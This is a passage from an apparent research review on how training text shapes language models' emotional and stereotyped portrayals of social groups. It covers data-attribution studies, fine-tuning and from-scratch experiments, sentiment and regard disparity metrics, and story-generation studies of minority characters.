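Because Dolma is open, researchers can also investigate where a particular output came from. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had OLMo 7B complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures probably liked to eat or was wearing. For every food or garment the model named, they searched Dolma for documents that mentioned the item near a mention of the culture and were mainly about that culture. They classed an item as memorised for a culture if the share of such documents was far higher for that culture than for the others.

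By this test, 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments came from memorised associations. Much of the rest was generic, such as T-shirts, or borrowed from another culture, as when the model described Koreans in kimonos. Cultures that appear often in Dolma had more memorised items, and some rare ones had none. These results concern food and clothing rather than emotion, but borrowing could matter for affective skew too. If the training text contains little about the Rohingya, a model may write about them using what it learned about Syrians or about refugees in general, and a count of sentences about the Rohingya would not detect this.

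Tracing works less well when an association has no distinctive item to search for. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked a later model, Olmo-3-7B, to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They asked each question 30 times directly and in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the model kept giving the same answer both ways, and shallow if the answer changed with the scenario.

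Deep biases affected 9.8% of the questions after pretraining and 12.6% after all tuning, so most were there from the start. Shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Among the answers that were most stable under rewording after SFT, 62.3% matched the pretrained model's top answer, compared with 20.7% among the least stable.

Vo and colleagues then searched the SFT data for the examples responsible, and sometimes found a likely one. For example, the pretrained model always gave 1 as its random number, while the SFT version usually gave 42, and the data contained a request for a random number with 42 as the answer. But for most biases no single example stood out, and they think the cause is probably spread across many. If social associations form in the same way, nobody will find a single article that taught a model to connect Muslims with bombs. These results can't show whether they do, because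 developers don't train models to avoid offending anyone about butterflies or big cats.

Retrieval tools can also make pretraining look more important than it is. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used one to find training documents related to a larger OLMo model's answers to moral questions in English, and 96.4% of those documents came from pretraining. There is far more pretraining text than tuning text, so most matches would come from pretraining even if tuning had more influence on the answers. The effects of tuning also vary. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured three reasoning biases in T5 and OLMo before and after instruction tuning. All three grew in T5, but in OLMo one grew and two shrank.

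### Fine-tuning on partisan tweets and news

Experiments that change the training text give stronger evidence than searches through it. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) studied the division between "us" and "them" by having models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". A classifier labelled the results as positive, neutral or negative.

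They ran the same test on human-written sentences from four web collections used for pretraining. The odds of being positive were 68% higher for "we" sentences, and the odds of being negative were 69% higher for "they" sentences. Most of the 56 models they tested were statistically indistinguishable from these human averages. A later study of Chinese models, *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025), found a similar division, with hostility towards "them" stronger than warmth towards "us" in models that had only been pretrained.

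Hu and colleagues judged that training large models from scratch on unbiased text would cost too much, so they fine-tuned three families of existing models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. Before fine-tuning, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative sentence were 82% higher for "they" than for "we". After fine-tuning, these figures rose to 361% and 550%. One small model, tuned on Republican tweets, completed "They are" with a remark about evil Democrats who had failed America.

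The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning on GPT-2 after removing some or all of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences, or both. Removing half made little difference, which suggests that the effect doesn't shrink in proportion to the amount of skewed text, so a model could pick up much of a skew from half as many examples. Removing all of both kinds brought the bias back to GPT-2's original level or below it, even though the remaining text was still partisan tweets. This ties the effect to those sentences rather than to Twitter's style. However, no version removed an equal number of random sentences, so the smaller amount of text may have played some part.

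Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, come closer to affective skew because they measured emotions towards named groups rather than hostility to an unnamed "they". They gave models questions such as "Why are old people so …?" and took the 200 most likely next words for each of five wordings. They then used an emotion dictionary to link these words to fear, anger, sadness, disgust, joy and other emotions, which gave each group an emotion profile. In one model, the words for Puerto Rico included "turbulent", "battered" and "haunted", and its profile was high in fear and sadness.

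They then fine-tuned five models on 4,354 articles from each of five outlets: the New Yorker, the Guardian, Reuters, Fox News and Breitbart. A single pass through the articles was enough to change the profiles. One model's words for police officers included "cold", "deadly" and "inept" after training on the New Yorker, and "polite", "loyal" and "exceptional" after training on Fox News. Another model came to associate Black women with violence after training on Fox News or Breitbart, but not on the other three. Some changes appeared after only about 1,000 articles, and fewer articles did not always produce smaller changes.

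The speed is striking, but any fine-tuning disturbs a model somewhat, so a change in a profile doesn't by itself show that the portrayal of the group caused it. The contrast over the police is better evidence, because the two versions moved in opposite directions from the same starting point. Choenni and colleagues warn that they examined only a few interesting examples and that readers should draw no firm conclusions about the newspapers.

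In their other main result, the emotion profiles of smaller and larger versions of the same models showed little or no correlation before any fine-tuning, even though both versions were trained on the same text for the same task. The highest correlation between any two models was 0.44, for a pair with different designs but the same training text. So the text matters, but a model's size and other design choices also affect which associations it learns.

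*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) fine-tuned Gemini, Llama and Mixtral on books and sorted their answers about various situations by religion, with similarly mixed results. For defacing a monument, the three models named Islam in similar shares of their answers (29%, 32% and 37%). For credit fraud, the share was 32% for Llama and 31% for Mixtral, but 2% for Gemini. The similarities might come from the books and the differences from each model's earlier training, but these percentages alone cannot separate the two influences.

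### Training from scratch on altered text

Fine-tuning adds to a model that already has associations, so a cleaner experiment is to change the pretraining text and train a new model from scratch. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, made this practical by using a small relative of BERT that learns from about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. Training it once takes about 30 GPU-hours, compared with over 500 for BERT.

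The study measured bias with two sets of test sentences, to see how often a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite. A score of 50 means no preference. These tests cover race, religion and gender, but they measure stereotypes, not emotions. The study also tracked language ability, because models that learn language better tend to score as more biased. Otherwise, a change that only made the model worse at language could look like a reduction in bias.

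The first experiment balanced gender. For every sentence with a gendered word, Trhlik and colleagues added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the collection 59% larger. This kept bias clearly lower. As a control, they duplicated an equal number of random sentences instead, which slowed learning by the same amount but reduced bias only slightly. They repeated the gender-balanced training with four random starting points and got nearly the same curves each time.

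In the second, they deleted every sentence that a classifier marked as toxic or hateful, about 3.4% of the total. Bias fell significantly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt language ability equally but didn't reduce bias as much. This control, which the experiment with partisan tweets lacked, shows that the content of the deleted sentences mattered.

Trhlik and colleagues also had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. This changed bias surprisingly little. They suspect that the rewriting model introduced biases of its own. The associations may also have survived because they were in the meaning rather than the tone, since a polite sentence can still portray the same group as criminals.

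The experiment that comes closest to testing affective skew used another language model to swap references to race and gender at random throughout the collection, so that each group appeared with each topic about equally often. If crime stories had named one group more than others, for example, they no longer did. The swap reduced bias more than gender balancing did, and language ability rose slightly, so weaker learning can't explain the result. The model that made the swaps may also have improved the text in other ways, such as fixing word order in poor sentences, but this seems unlikely to explain the lower bias.

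*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) varied the whole training collection instead. It compared GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2 and Mistral models trained on a new collection of healthcare text with others trained on two general web collections. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic and Latino Americans was most often negative (12.6%), and text about Asian Americans was most often positive (44.3%). The models trained on healthcare text produced more neutral text for prompts about ethnicity. This could be because medical writing portrays the groups more evenly, or because it is unemotional about everyone.

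### How strong is the causal case?

There is a strong case that skewed text can create or strengthen associations with groups. The controlled runs by Trhlik and colleagues are the best evidence, because the models had the same design and only the text differed. Hu and colleagues removed hostile and self-praising sentences from training text, and their results support the same conclusion with a different kind of model and a different measure.

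The evidence is weaker for affective skew in particular. The best-controlled experiments measured stereotypes or the treatment of "us" and "them", while the studies of emotion or sentiment towards named minorities mostly report correlations or selected examples. The same mechanism probably applies, since next-token prediction should learn to associate refugees with misery in the same way that it learns to associate nurses with women. It is unclear how much of a modern assistant's behaviour this explains, because the controlled models were tiny by current standards and had no preference tuning, and the results for OLMo show that later training can even reverse a skew.

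A direct test would not need much computing, at about 30 hours per run. Researchers could take one group, keep the number of sentences about it fixed, and vary the shares that show its members as attackers, as victims or in everyday life. They could then train several small models on each version and measure fear, pity and regard separately. The results would also show whether a model trained mostly on text about a group's suffering learns to associate its members with pity, with fear, or just with bad events.

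## Sentiment and regard scores of text generated about groups

Retraining on altered text is practical for small models but too expensive for large ones. Researchers usually study large models by having the finished model write about different groups and scoring the results with software. They have done this since GPT-2, so scores exist for several generations of models, but they still dispute what a low score means.

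### How the method works

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, used a typical version to test Gopher, a model built by DeepMind:

1. Write sentence openings with a gap for the group, such as "The ___ person could". For race and religion they used 34 of these templates.
2. Fill the gap with each group's name in turn, and also make a version that names no group ("The person could").
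3. Have the model complete each opening 100 times, choosing words partly at random so that the completions differ.
4. Remove the opening and give the rest to a sentiment classifier, which scores it from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).
5. Compare the groups' scores.

They preferred more templates to more completions per template, because the results of a single template can be misleading. For the last step, they used this measure of disparity:

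Disparity = (1/|G|) × Σ W₁(P_g, P_all)

G is the set of groups, |G| is the number of groups, P_g is the distribution of scores for group g, and P_all is the distribution for all groups pooled. W₁, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is how far the scores in one distribution would have to move, on average, to turn it into the other. For two lists of equal length, it is the average absolute difference between scores in the same position after both lists are sorted.

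Suppose a model writes four texts about each of two groups. Group A's texts all score 0.5, and group B's score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The pooled list has eight scores, so each score in a group's own list counts twice to make the lists the same length.

| | Scores in order | Average distance from pooled list |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | |
| Group A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.6 / 8 = 0.2 |
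| Group B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.6 / 8 = 0.2 |

The disparity is 0.2, although both groups average 0.5. Comparing averages would not have shown that half the texts about group B are very negative. But if all four of B's texts had scored 0.1, the disparity would also have been 0.2. The measure doesn't show which group was portrayed more negatively, or whether either was, so it is of little use without the scores for each group.

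Other papers use simpler measures. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), which tests models as recent as GPT-5.5, subtracts the lowest group average from the highest. This gap is easy to interpret, but adding more groups cannot narrow it and may widen it. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) calculates the gap between groups separately for the shares of positive, neutral and negative texts, then averages the three gaps.

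### Early results, from GPT-2 to Gopher

Sheng and colleagues gave GPT-2 five sentence openings about respect (such as "was known for") and five about jobs (such as "worked as"), and scored 500 texts per group for each type of opening. With the respect openings, GPT-2 wrote more negatively about Black people, men and gay people than about white people, women and straight people. With the job openings, it wrote more negatively about women than about men, partly because it often described women as prostitutes.

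The researchers scored these texts for sentiment and regard. Human ratings of the two correlated at 0.95 for sentences about respect but only 0.70 for sentences about jobs, which can describe a degrading job without using negative words. The regard classifier also found larger gaps in negative text than the sentiment tool did. However, the regard classifier was trained on only 212 sentences. It got nearly 80% right on a test of 30 sentences, so its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%.

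*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) uses 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia instead of hand-written templates. The openings for race each name a real person, such as Bruce Lee or Isaac Hayes. The researchers had GPT-2, BERT and three versions of the CTRL model complete the openings, and compared the results with the original Wikipedia sentences. Across all these sources, 8.2% of texts about African Americans had negative sentiment, compared with 7.5% for European Americans, 7.0% for Hispanic and Latino Americans and 4.9% for Asian Americans.

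They concluded that most of the models were more biased than Wikipedia, but their regard scores for race don't support this. GPT-2 showed negative regard in 30.6% of texts about African Americans and 30.3% of those about European Americans. In Wikipedia the figures were 13.8% and 12.5%. GPT-2 was much more negative about both groups, but the gap between the groups was smaller than in Wikipedia. Wikipedia had a larger gap in negative regard than any of the five models.

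The results for religion are closer to affective skew. About 10.4% of texts about Islam were negative, compared with 3.9% for Buddhism, though atheism was highest at 13.2%. GPT-2's texts expressed fear 2.7 percentage points more often for Islam than for Christianity, while in Wikipedia fear was slightly more common for Christianity. The openings were often about the religion rather than its followers ("As a religion, Islam emphasizes the"), so the results may not apply to stories about Muslims.

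OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, scored the sentiment of the words that models of seven sizes used about different races. Asian people ranked highest in three of the seven models and Black people ranked lowest in five, with slightly smaller differences in the larger models. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes the same scores as generally lower for white people than for other groups, including Black people, but it is safer to rely on the results as reported in the GPT-3 paper.

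Their description fits Gopher better. Among races, Rae and colleagues found notably low scores for both white and Black people, while prompts that named no race scored slightly above neutral. Atheists scored low among religions. Countries fell into two clusters, and all the Middle Eastern countries were in the lower-scoring one. Completions about Syria used words such as "flee" and "escape" more often than those about Iceland, which used "visit" and "eat" more often.

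The Gopher family includes six models, the largest over 6,000 times the size of the smallest. Scores showed no clear trend with size, apart from a slight decline for some races and religions. This isn't surprising, because a larger model is better at predicting its training text, including any skew in it.

### Scores for newer models

Recent models write positively about almost everyone. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found few notable differences between groups in text by GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+ and a large Llama model. The clearest difference was in Llama's texts about Asian people, which had a median score of 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with at least 0.17 for every other ethnic group. Among age groups, baby boomers scored highest in Claude's texts and lowest in Command R+'s. Gaps this small and inconsistent don't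 seem to reflect a skew that all four models learned from similar text.

*Debias It Yourself* (2026) tested a small Llama model on openings about respect and jobs. Of 6,000 texts, 10.7% had negative regard and 45.5% had positive regard. The negative share was far lower than GPT-2's on the Wikipedia openings, but the prompts differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much models have improved. Teaching the model strategies against bias cut the negative share to 5.6% and raised the positive share to 73.5%. The true reduction in the negative share could be anywhere from about half a percentage point to more than ten.

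Gaps also appear in more practical tasks. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 explained unfavourable decisions about people. Every model's explanations were positive on average, but six gaps in sentiment between groups remained after correcting for the number of comparisons. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than girls when explaining predictions of poor school results (0.37 against 0.44). The gaps tended to disfavour groups that people associate with worse outcomes in that area, as one would expect if the models had learned such associations from text.

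Sentiment scores are becoming less informative. If nearly every text is cheerful, the scores will differ little between groups, even if the plots differ greatly. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) had to prompt models for stories with other moods because the models' default stories were so consistently positive.

### Skew in the classifier

The classifier that scores the text may share the skew it is meant to detect, just as the word list used on the New York Times rated "gay" as less pleasant than "heterosexual". Researchers would then wrongly attribute that skew to the model that wrote the text. When Rae and colleagues used Gopher to detect toxic comments, it tended to mark harmless comments about Muslims as toxic and to miss toxic ones about atheists.

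The regard classifier was trained on sentences about Black and white people, women and men, and gay and straight people, so Dhamala and colleagues used it only for gender and for African and European Americans. Scoring regard in text about the Rohingya would need a classifier validated on such text.

One way to reduce the classifier's own bias is to hide the group from it. Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of religions with "XYZ" before scoring. The Gopher test removes the opening for a similar purpose. Neither method fully hides the group, because a completion can mention a mosque or repeat the group's name. Dhamala and colleagues also checked their sentiment scores against human ratings and found good agreement. But a classifier can agree with people on most texts and still make more mistakes about one group. A more informative test would give the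 classifier sentences that differ only in the group named and measure the difference in its scores.

### Painful subjects

Truthful accounts of persecution score as negative in model-written text, just as they do in news. Guidetti and Ryan (2026) illustrate this difficulty in *From Minds to Models*. They asked three older ChatGPT models 14 questions in nine versions, eight naming a group and one naming none. For example, one asked about a successful entrepreneur from the Indigenous Australian community. On a scale from −1 to 1, replies about Europeans averaged 0.60, those about Indigenous Australians 0.28 and those about Middle Eastern people 0.27.

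The evidence that these differences are real is weak. Each model answered each question only once. Race had a small effect that was significant in a standard test (p = 0.042) but not in a test based on the rank order of the scores. No two groups differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.

Guidetti and Ryan argue that even a reliable gap in scores would not show prejudice, because replies about Indigenous Australians are likely to mention colonisation and dispossession. They did not check how many replies did so. Future studies could record whether each reply mentions these subjects, or use only questions unlikely to bring up painful history.

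In the study of explained decisions, when the researchers labelled students' health as bad, GPT-4o mini's sentiment score fell from 0.50 to 0.39 in explanations that mentioned health, but only from 0.40 to 0.38 in those that did not. Most of the drop was therefore tied to the topic of health rather than to a generally colder tone. This only partly defends the model, because the model also determined which explanations mentioned health.

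Measuring regard solves part of the problem, because being attacked or driven out does not lower regard for the victim. But this also makes regard a poor test for the victim pattern, since a model could make every Rohingya character a suffering refugee, describe them all with respect, and get an excellent regard score. Researchers also have to count topics to detect this pattern.

### Groups that usually go unnamed

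English-language writers often mention that a president is Black but rarely that one is white. Linguists call such an assumed identity "unmarked". Phrases like "the white man" are therefore unusual, and much of the text that contains them is about race. In Gopher's completions, "white" appeared with words such as "racist" and "privilege", while prompts that named no group led to "life", "time" and "car". The low score for white people probably reflects arguments about racism more than a low opinion of them.

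Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, tested this problem in models that classify text. They fine-tuned ten models to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, then gave them template sentences that named one of six racial groups. On one set of templates, most of the models wrongly labelled sentences about white people as negative more often than the average for all groups. All ten were also less likely to label these sentences too positively. The pattern was similar but weaker on another set, while on a set of job descriptions many models showed only the second effect. Prompting models to label the sentences, without fine-tuning them, gave similar results.

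These errors affect both steps of the standard method, since the template may prompt unusual text and the classifier may then misread it. Some models made similar errors about African Americans. A small gap between the scores for Black and white people may therefore mean little if both scores are low for different reasons. Gopher's scores for the two groups were nearly equal, but the model may still write differently about Black people and about white people whose race goes unmentioned.

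Markedness is still only a conjectured cause. Testing it would require training a model on text that names every group's race equally often, which Kohankhaki and colleagues left to future work because of the cost. They did find similar irregularities for gender and sexuality, which supports the idea. Wrongly negative labels varied least between groups for two of the newer models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so the problem may be shrinking.

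Adding a prompt that names no group helps, but "the person" in a model's text is not always white. Personal names avoid the unusual wording, but BOLD uses famous names, so its scores also reflect information from the training text about those people's lives. The objection matters less for comparisons between groups that writers usually name, such as Muslims and Hindus.

### What would an unskewed output look like?

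Every disparity score depends on a standard of correct output. The measure used for Gopher is zero only when all groups have the same distribution of scores, so its standard is equality between groups. Dhamala and colleagues compared models with Wikipedia, so their standard is agreement with Wikipedia's text. A third possible standard is agreement with the world, under which a model should mention hardship about as often as the group experiences it.

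These standards conflict. Suppose a model writes short texts about ordinary people in Syria and Iceland, and mentions war in 20% of those about Syrians and 1% of those about Icelanders. Suppose also that war appears in 60% of the training text about Syrians and 1% of that about Icelanders, and that it currently disrupts the lives of 20% and 1% of them. (All these figures are invented.)

| Standard | What it requires | Result for the model |
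|---|---|---|
| Equality between groups | The same share for both | 19 points too much war for Syrians |
| Agreement with the corpus | 60% and 1% | 40 points too little war for Syrians |
| Agreement with the world | 20% and 1% | Correct |

Equality and agreement with the corpus also conflict as standards on real data. In the Wikipedia passages that *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* used for comparison, Hispanic and Latino Americans had the highest share of negative text, and most of the models generated a smaller share of negative text about them. This was an improvement by the first standard but an error by the second.

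Agreement with the corpus is the weakest standard for judging skew in a model's output, because it counts any skew in the corpus as correct. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that BOLD may inherit Wikipedia's biases. Comparing a model's output with its training text can still show whether the output is more skewed than the text.

Judging text by how well it matches the world sounds better, but that match is hard to define. A Syrian teacher who has fled her home may still spend most of her day teaching, cooking and arguing with her children. Whether a fair text about her should mention the war depends on whether the standard measures how many people the war has affected or how those people spend their time.

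*MASCRDM* (2026) uses another standard, emotional neutrality, and treats the scores closest to zero as best for every group. This standard would rate a flat description of a massacre above a warm description of a wedding.

### Erasing suffering or making it the default

A strong argument against simply making the scores equal is that the easiest way to raise a persecuted group's sentiment score is to leave out the persecution. A model that did this would give false answers about the Rohingya or the Yezidis, and it would mislead readers most about the groups that had been persecuted most. Overly positive text is a realistic risk. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared sentences in this dialect written by people and by models, and found an average sentiment score of 0.260 for GPT-4o's sentences and 0.135 for the human ones.

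The case against making suffering the default is just as strong. Each sad story about a Syrian may be true to life, but a reader who asks for a hundred stories and gets only stories about refugees comes to see Syrians only as refugees. Checking each story for accuracy would not reveal this harm, because it comes from the whole set. People from the group who ask for a birthday poem or a detective story would also keep getting text about their group's painful history without asking for it.

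These two cases conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different requests. The Gopher test used both "The history of ___ is characterized by" and "My friend from ___ told me that" as openings for countries. An accurate completion of the first will often be more negative for Syria than for Iceland, and a model that made them equal would obscure a real difference. The second could be about anything, and there is no good reason for the Syrian friend to bring bad news more often than the Icelandic one. An average over both mixes a justified difference with an unjustified one. It would be better to score them separately, judging openings about history by accuracy and those that leave the topic open by equality across countries.

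## Crime, hardship and pity in model-written stories and replies

Some researchers read the texts that models write, or count particular words, names and roles in them, because a sentiment score doesn't show who committed the crime in a story or who needed rescuing. Their results depend heavily on the prompt. A request for a story about a robbery will produce a robber whichever group it names, so the most informative prompts mention no crime or hardship and resemble real user requests.

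### Violence in completions about Muslims

The best-known result of this kind concerns GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, in a version not tuned to follow instructions. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, gave it the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted a completion as violent if it contained any of 26 words, word parts and phrases, including "shooting", "bomb", "behead" and "threw chairs". By this count, 66 completions were violent. The rate was 13–15% when the opening named Christians, and also much lower for the other religious groups they tested. With 100 completions, the true rate for Muslims could plausibly be about 56% to 75%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

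The keyword count is crude. It also matches parts of words, so "ax" would match "relax" and "taxi". In one completion printed in the paper, two Muslims order "two shots of vodka" with their steaks, which would count as violent because "shot" is on the list. Such false matches can affect every religion, so they probably explain little of the roughly fifty-point gap. A bigger problem is that the count doesn't record who attacked whom. A completion in which a gunman shot the two Muslims would count the same as one in which they shot someone else, so the 66% may mix the threat and victim patterns.

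A second test gives clearer evidence of an association with threat. When Abid and colleagues had GPT-3 complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", it answered "terrorist" 23% of the time. No stereotypical noun was as common for any other religious group tested. For "Jewish", for example, it answered "money" 5% of the time.

The opening about two Muslims doesn't mention violence, and the completions stayed consistently violent even when the two walked into a mosque "to worship peacefully". But the opening isn't entirely neutral, because bar jokes usually start this way and often rely on stereotypes.

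Abid and colleagues then began the prompt with a compliment, such as "Muslims are hard-working." Across 50 positive adjectives and 500 completions, the share of violent completions fell to 46%. With the six best adjectives, it fell to 20% in a new round of 120 completions. The new round was important because the first had only about ten completions per adjective, so some adjectives would have looked effective by luck.

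Describing the Muslims in the prompt as "calm" made no significant difference, whereas "hard-working" and "luxurious" worked well. After "luxurious", the completions were often about restaurant bills and expensive whisky, though in one of them the two Muslims still robbed a bank. The adjectives that worked seem to have changed the topic without removing the model's association between Muslims and violence.

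Few people now ask a model to finish half a sentence, so this test differs greatly from ordinary use. Later replications used tuned models. In one of these, described earlier, most of the violence by Muslim characters appeared in responses to prompts that included a personal name.

### Warnings about Algerians and Roma

*Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026), an article for the French technology site Next, describes a more recent example from a video that the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted in August 2026. She typed the French for "I am alone with an Italian" into Google, using the feminine form of "alone". The AI summary above the results included advice to enjoy the Italian charm, but to listen to her intuition if she didn't feel safe. When she changed "Italian" to "Algerian", the second sentence of the summary gave the police number in case she felt in danger.

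Next extended the experiment to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. All three favoured the Western nationalities in the test and disfavoured several African ones, to varying degrees. They also presented "gitans", a common French word for Roma, as dangerous from the outset. Saliou attributes this to widespread prejudice against Roma.

A woman who types such a sentence in earnest may be frightened, and giving her the police number is sensible, but it would be equally sensible if the man were Italian. The video is only an anecdote, since AI summaries can change from one search to the next. Google's summaries also draw on the web pages that the search finds, so the warning may have come from those pages and not from the model's own associations. The result for Roma is harder to dismiss because three companies' chatbots gave it. To measure the difference, researchers could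 ask each question a few hundred times and count how often the reply mentions danger.

### Star students and struggling students

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, left race, gender and sexuality out of their prompts and looked at which characters the models invented. In 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 for stories of at most 100 words, and collected 500,000 texts. The prompts covered 50 situations: 15 about school subjects (learning), 15 about jobs (labour) and 20 about partners, friends or siblings (love). Each situation had a neutral version and a version with unequal roles. For example, one neutral prompt describes a student who excels in science class, and the unequal version describes "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class".

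To infer race, the researchers compared characters' first names with the names of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their race. A name counted towards several groups in proportion, so Maria was 72.3% Latina and John was 88.0% White. Wikipedia supplied names for Middle Eastern, North African and Pacific Islander people, whom the voter data doesn't list separately. Pronouns and titles indicated gender. They then calculated a subordination ratio for each group:

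Subordination ratio = share of the group among subordinate characters / share of the group among dominant characters

The table shows how often characters with some common names appear as the struggling student and as the star in the stories about school. The last column is the number of struggling students divided by the number of stars, so a ratio above 1 means that the group appears more often as the struggling student.

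| Name | Neutral stories | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 | none were stars |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

In the 75,000 school stories that the models wrote with unequal roles, Maria was the struggling student about 18% of the time. By contrast, PaLM 2 repeatedly used Amari, a mostly Black name, for star students. In the stories about work and relationships, all the most common minority names appeared mainly in subordinate roles.

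Shieh and colleagues also calculated ratios for men and women of each race, by model and type of story. Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters were subordinate in 104 of 120 combinations, and White characters in 1 of 30.

Minority characters were also scarce in the neutral stories, where 71% to 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and type of story. In the neutral stories about work, Middle Eastern and North African characters appeared at 0.22 times their share of the population. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, in *We Don’t Talk About That*, similarly found that models writing in Swedish and English often treated dominant identities as the default. Overall, the stories resemble skewed news coverage in that minority characters appear mainly as people with problems.

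*Laissez-Faire Harms* is describing its most extreme results when its abstract states that subordinate portrayals are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely. The highest ratio, about 1,309, was for male Latino students in stories by Claude 2.0. Ratios get this large when a group has almost no dominant characters, so a few more Latino star students would have lowered this one sharply. The plain counts in the table are therefore better evidence.

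The wording of the prompts may also have contributed to the result. Only the star student is described as "American", which suggests that the other student might be foreign. In many stories, the other character was foreign. Ahmed came from Cairo and struggled with the language, and Priya, a new employee from India, had to adjust to American work culture. In one Claude 2.0 story, Maria had recently moved from Mexico and needed John's help in Spanish class, although Spanish was her first language. Rerunning the prompts without "American" would show how much of the effect the word causes. The word can't easily explain the results for Jamal, a name common among Black Americans, who appeared in the subordinate role in 154 work stories and in the dominant role in one.

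Some stories fit the victim pattern better than those in which a character only needs a tutor. In one, Jamal has lost his job and is struggling to feed three children until a social worker called Sara rescues him. Some ChatGPT 4 stories gave Ahmed a "war-torn" homeland. Of the 13 stories that mentioned an Inuit character, 12 were about a sick patient, and openly gay or transgender characters most often appeared as people who had lost their homes after coming out. The last two findings come from very few stories, and the printed examples answered prompts about a doctor with a patient and a social worker handling crises. These prompts require a character in trouble, so the model chose only who that character would be.

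These prompts are still fairly close to ordinary use. A teacher might ask a chatbot for a short story about one student helping another. The kindly story about John and Maria would seem fine on its own, because the pattern appears only across thousands of stories.

### Poverty and origin in stories from 2026

The models in that study are now old, but *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the team works for Giskard, which sells AI testing and so has a commercial interest in finding faults. Giskard has published the stories and the code, so others can check the results.

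Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as "low income" or "Muslim", and placed them in one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview or playing chess. With 79 traits and ten languages, this produced about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's other traits. The study measured the connection between a trait given in the prompt and one added in the story using lift, which is pointwise mutual information (PMI) without the logarithm.

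For example, if 10% of all characters are immigrants but 21% of low-income characters are, the lift is 2.1. The researchers kept only statistically reliable pairs with a lift of at least 2. They asked 247 people in Britain whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, and classed a pair as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

Every model produced harmful pairs, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. More capable models did no better. The pairs below are all in the harmful group:

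| Trait in the prompt | Trait the model added | Models (of 23) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Little education | 23 | 2.6 |
| From South or Central America | Little education | 14 | 2.4 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 | 3.5 |
| Low income | Immigrant | 6 | 2.1 |
| Low income | From sub-Saharan Africa | 3 | 2.3 |
| Low income | From North Africa | 3 | 2.1 |
| Low income | Muslim | 1 | 2.1 |

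Harmful pairs were common, but most concerned class, work and education. Pairs linking poverty to a minority background appeared in only a few models, at least when stories from all ten languages were combined. Some of the harmful labels are also debatable. About eight people rated each pair, and one pair they found harmful linked rural characters with being retired.

The results differed greatly between languages. In a typical model, roughly half of the harmful pairs appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. English prompts, for example, produced Latin American immigrant characters with little education. But Le Jeune and colleagues found that Muslim characters were disproportionately likely to be immigrants in all ten languages, and to have insecure jobs in nine. Most studies use only English and would miss many associations. The warnings about Algerians and Roma, for instance,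 came from French prompts.

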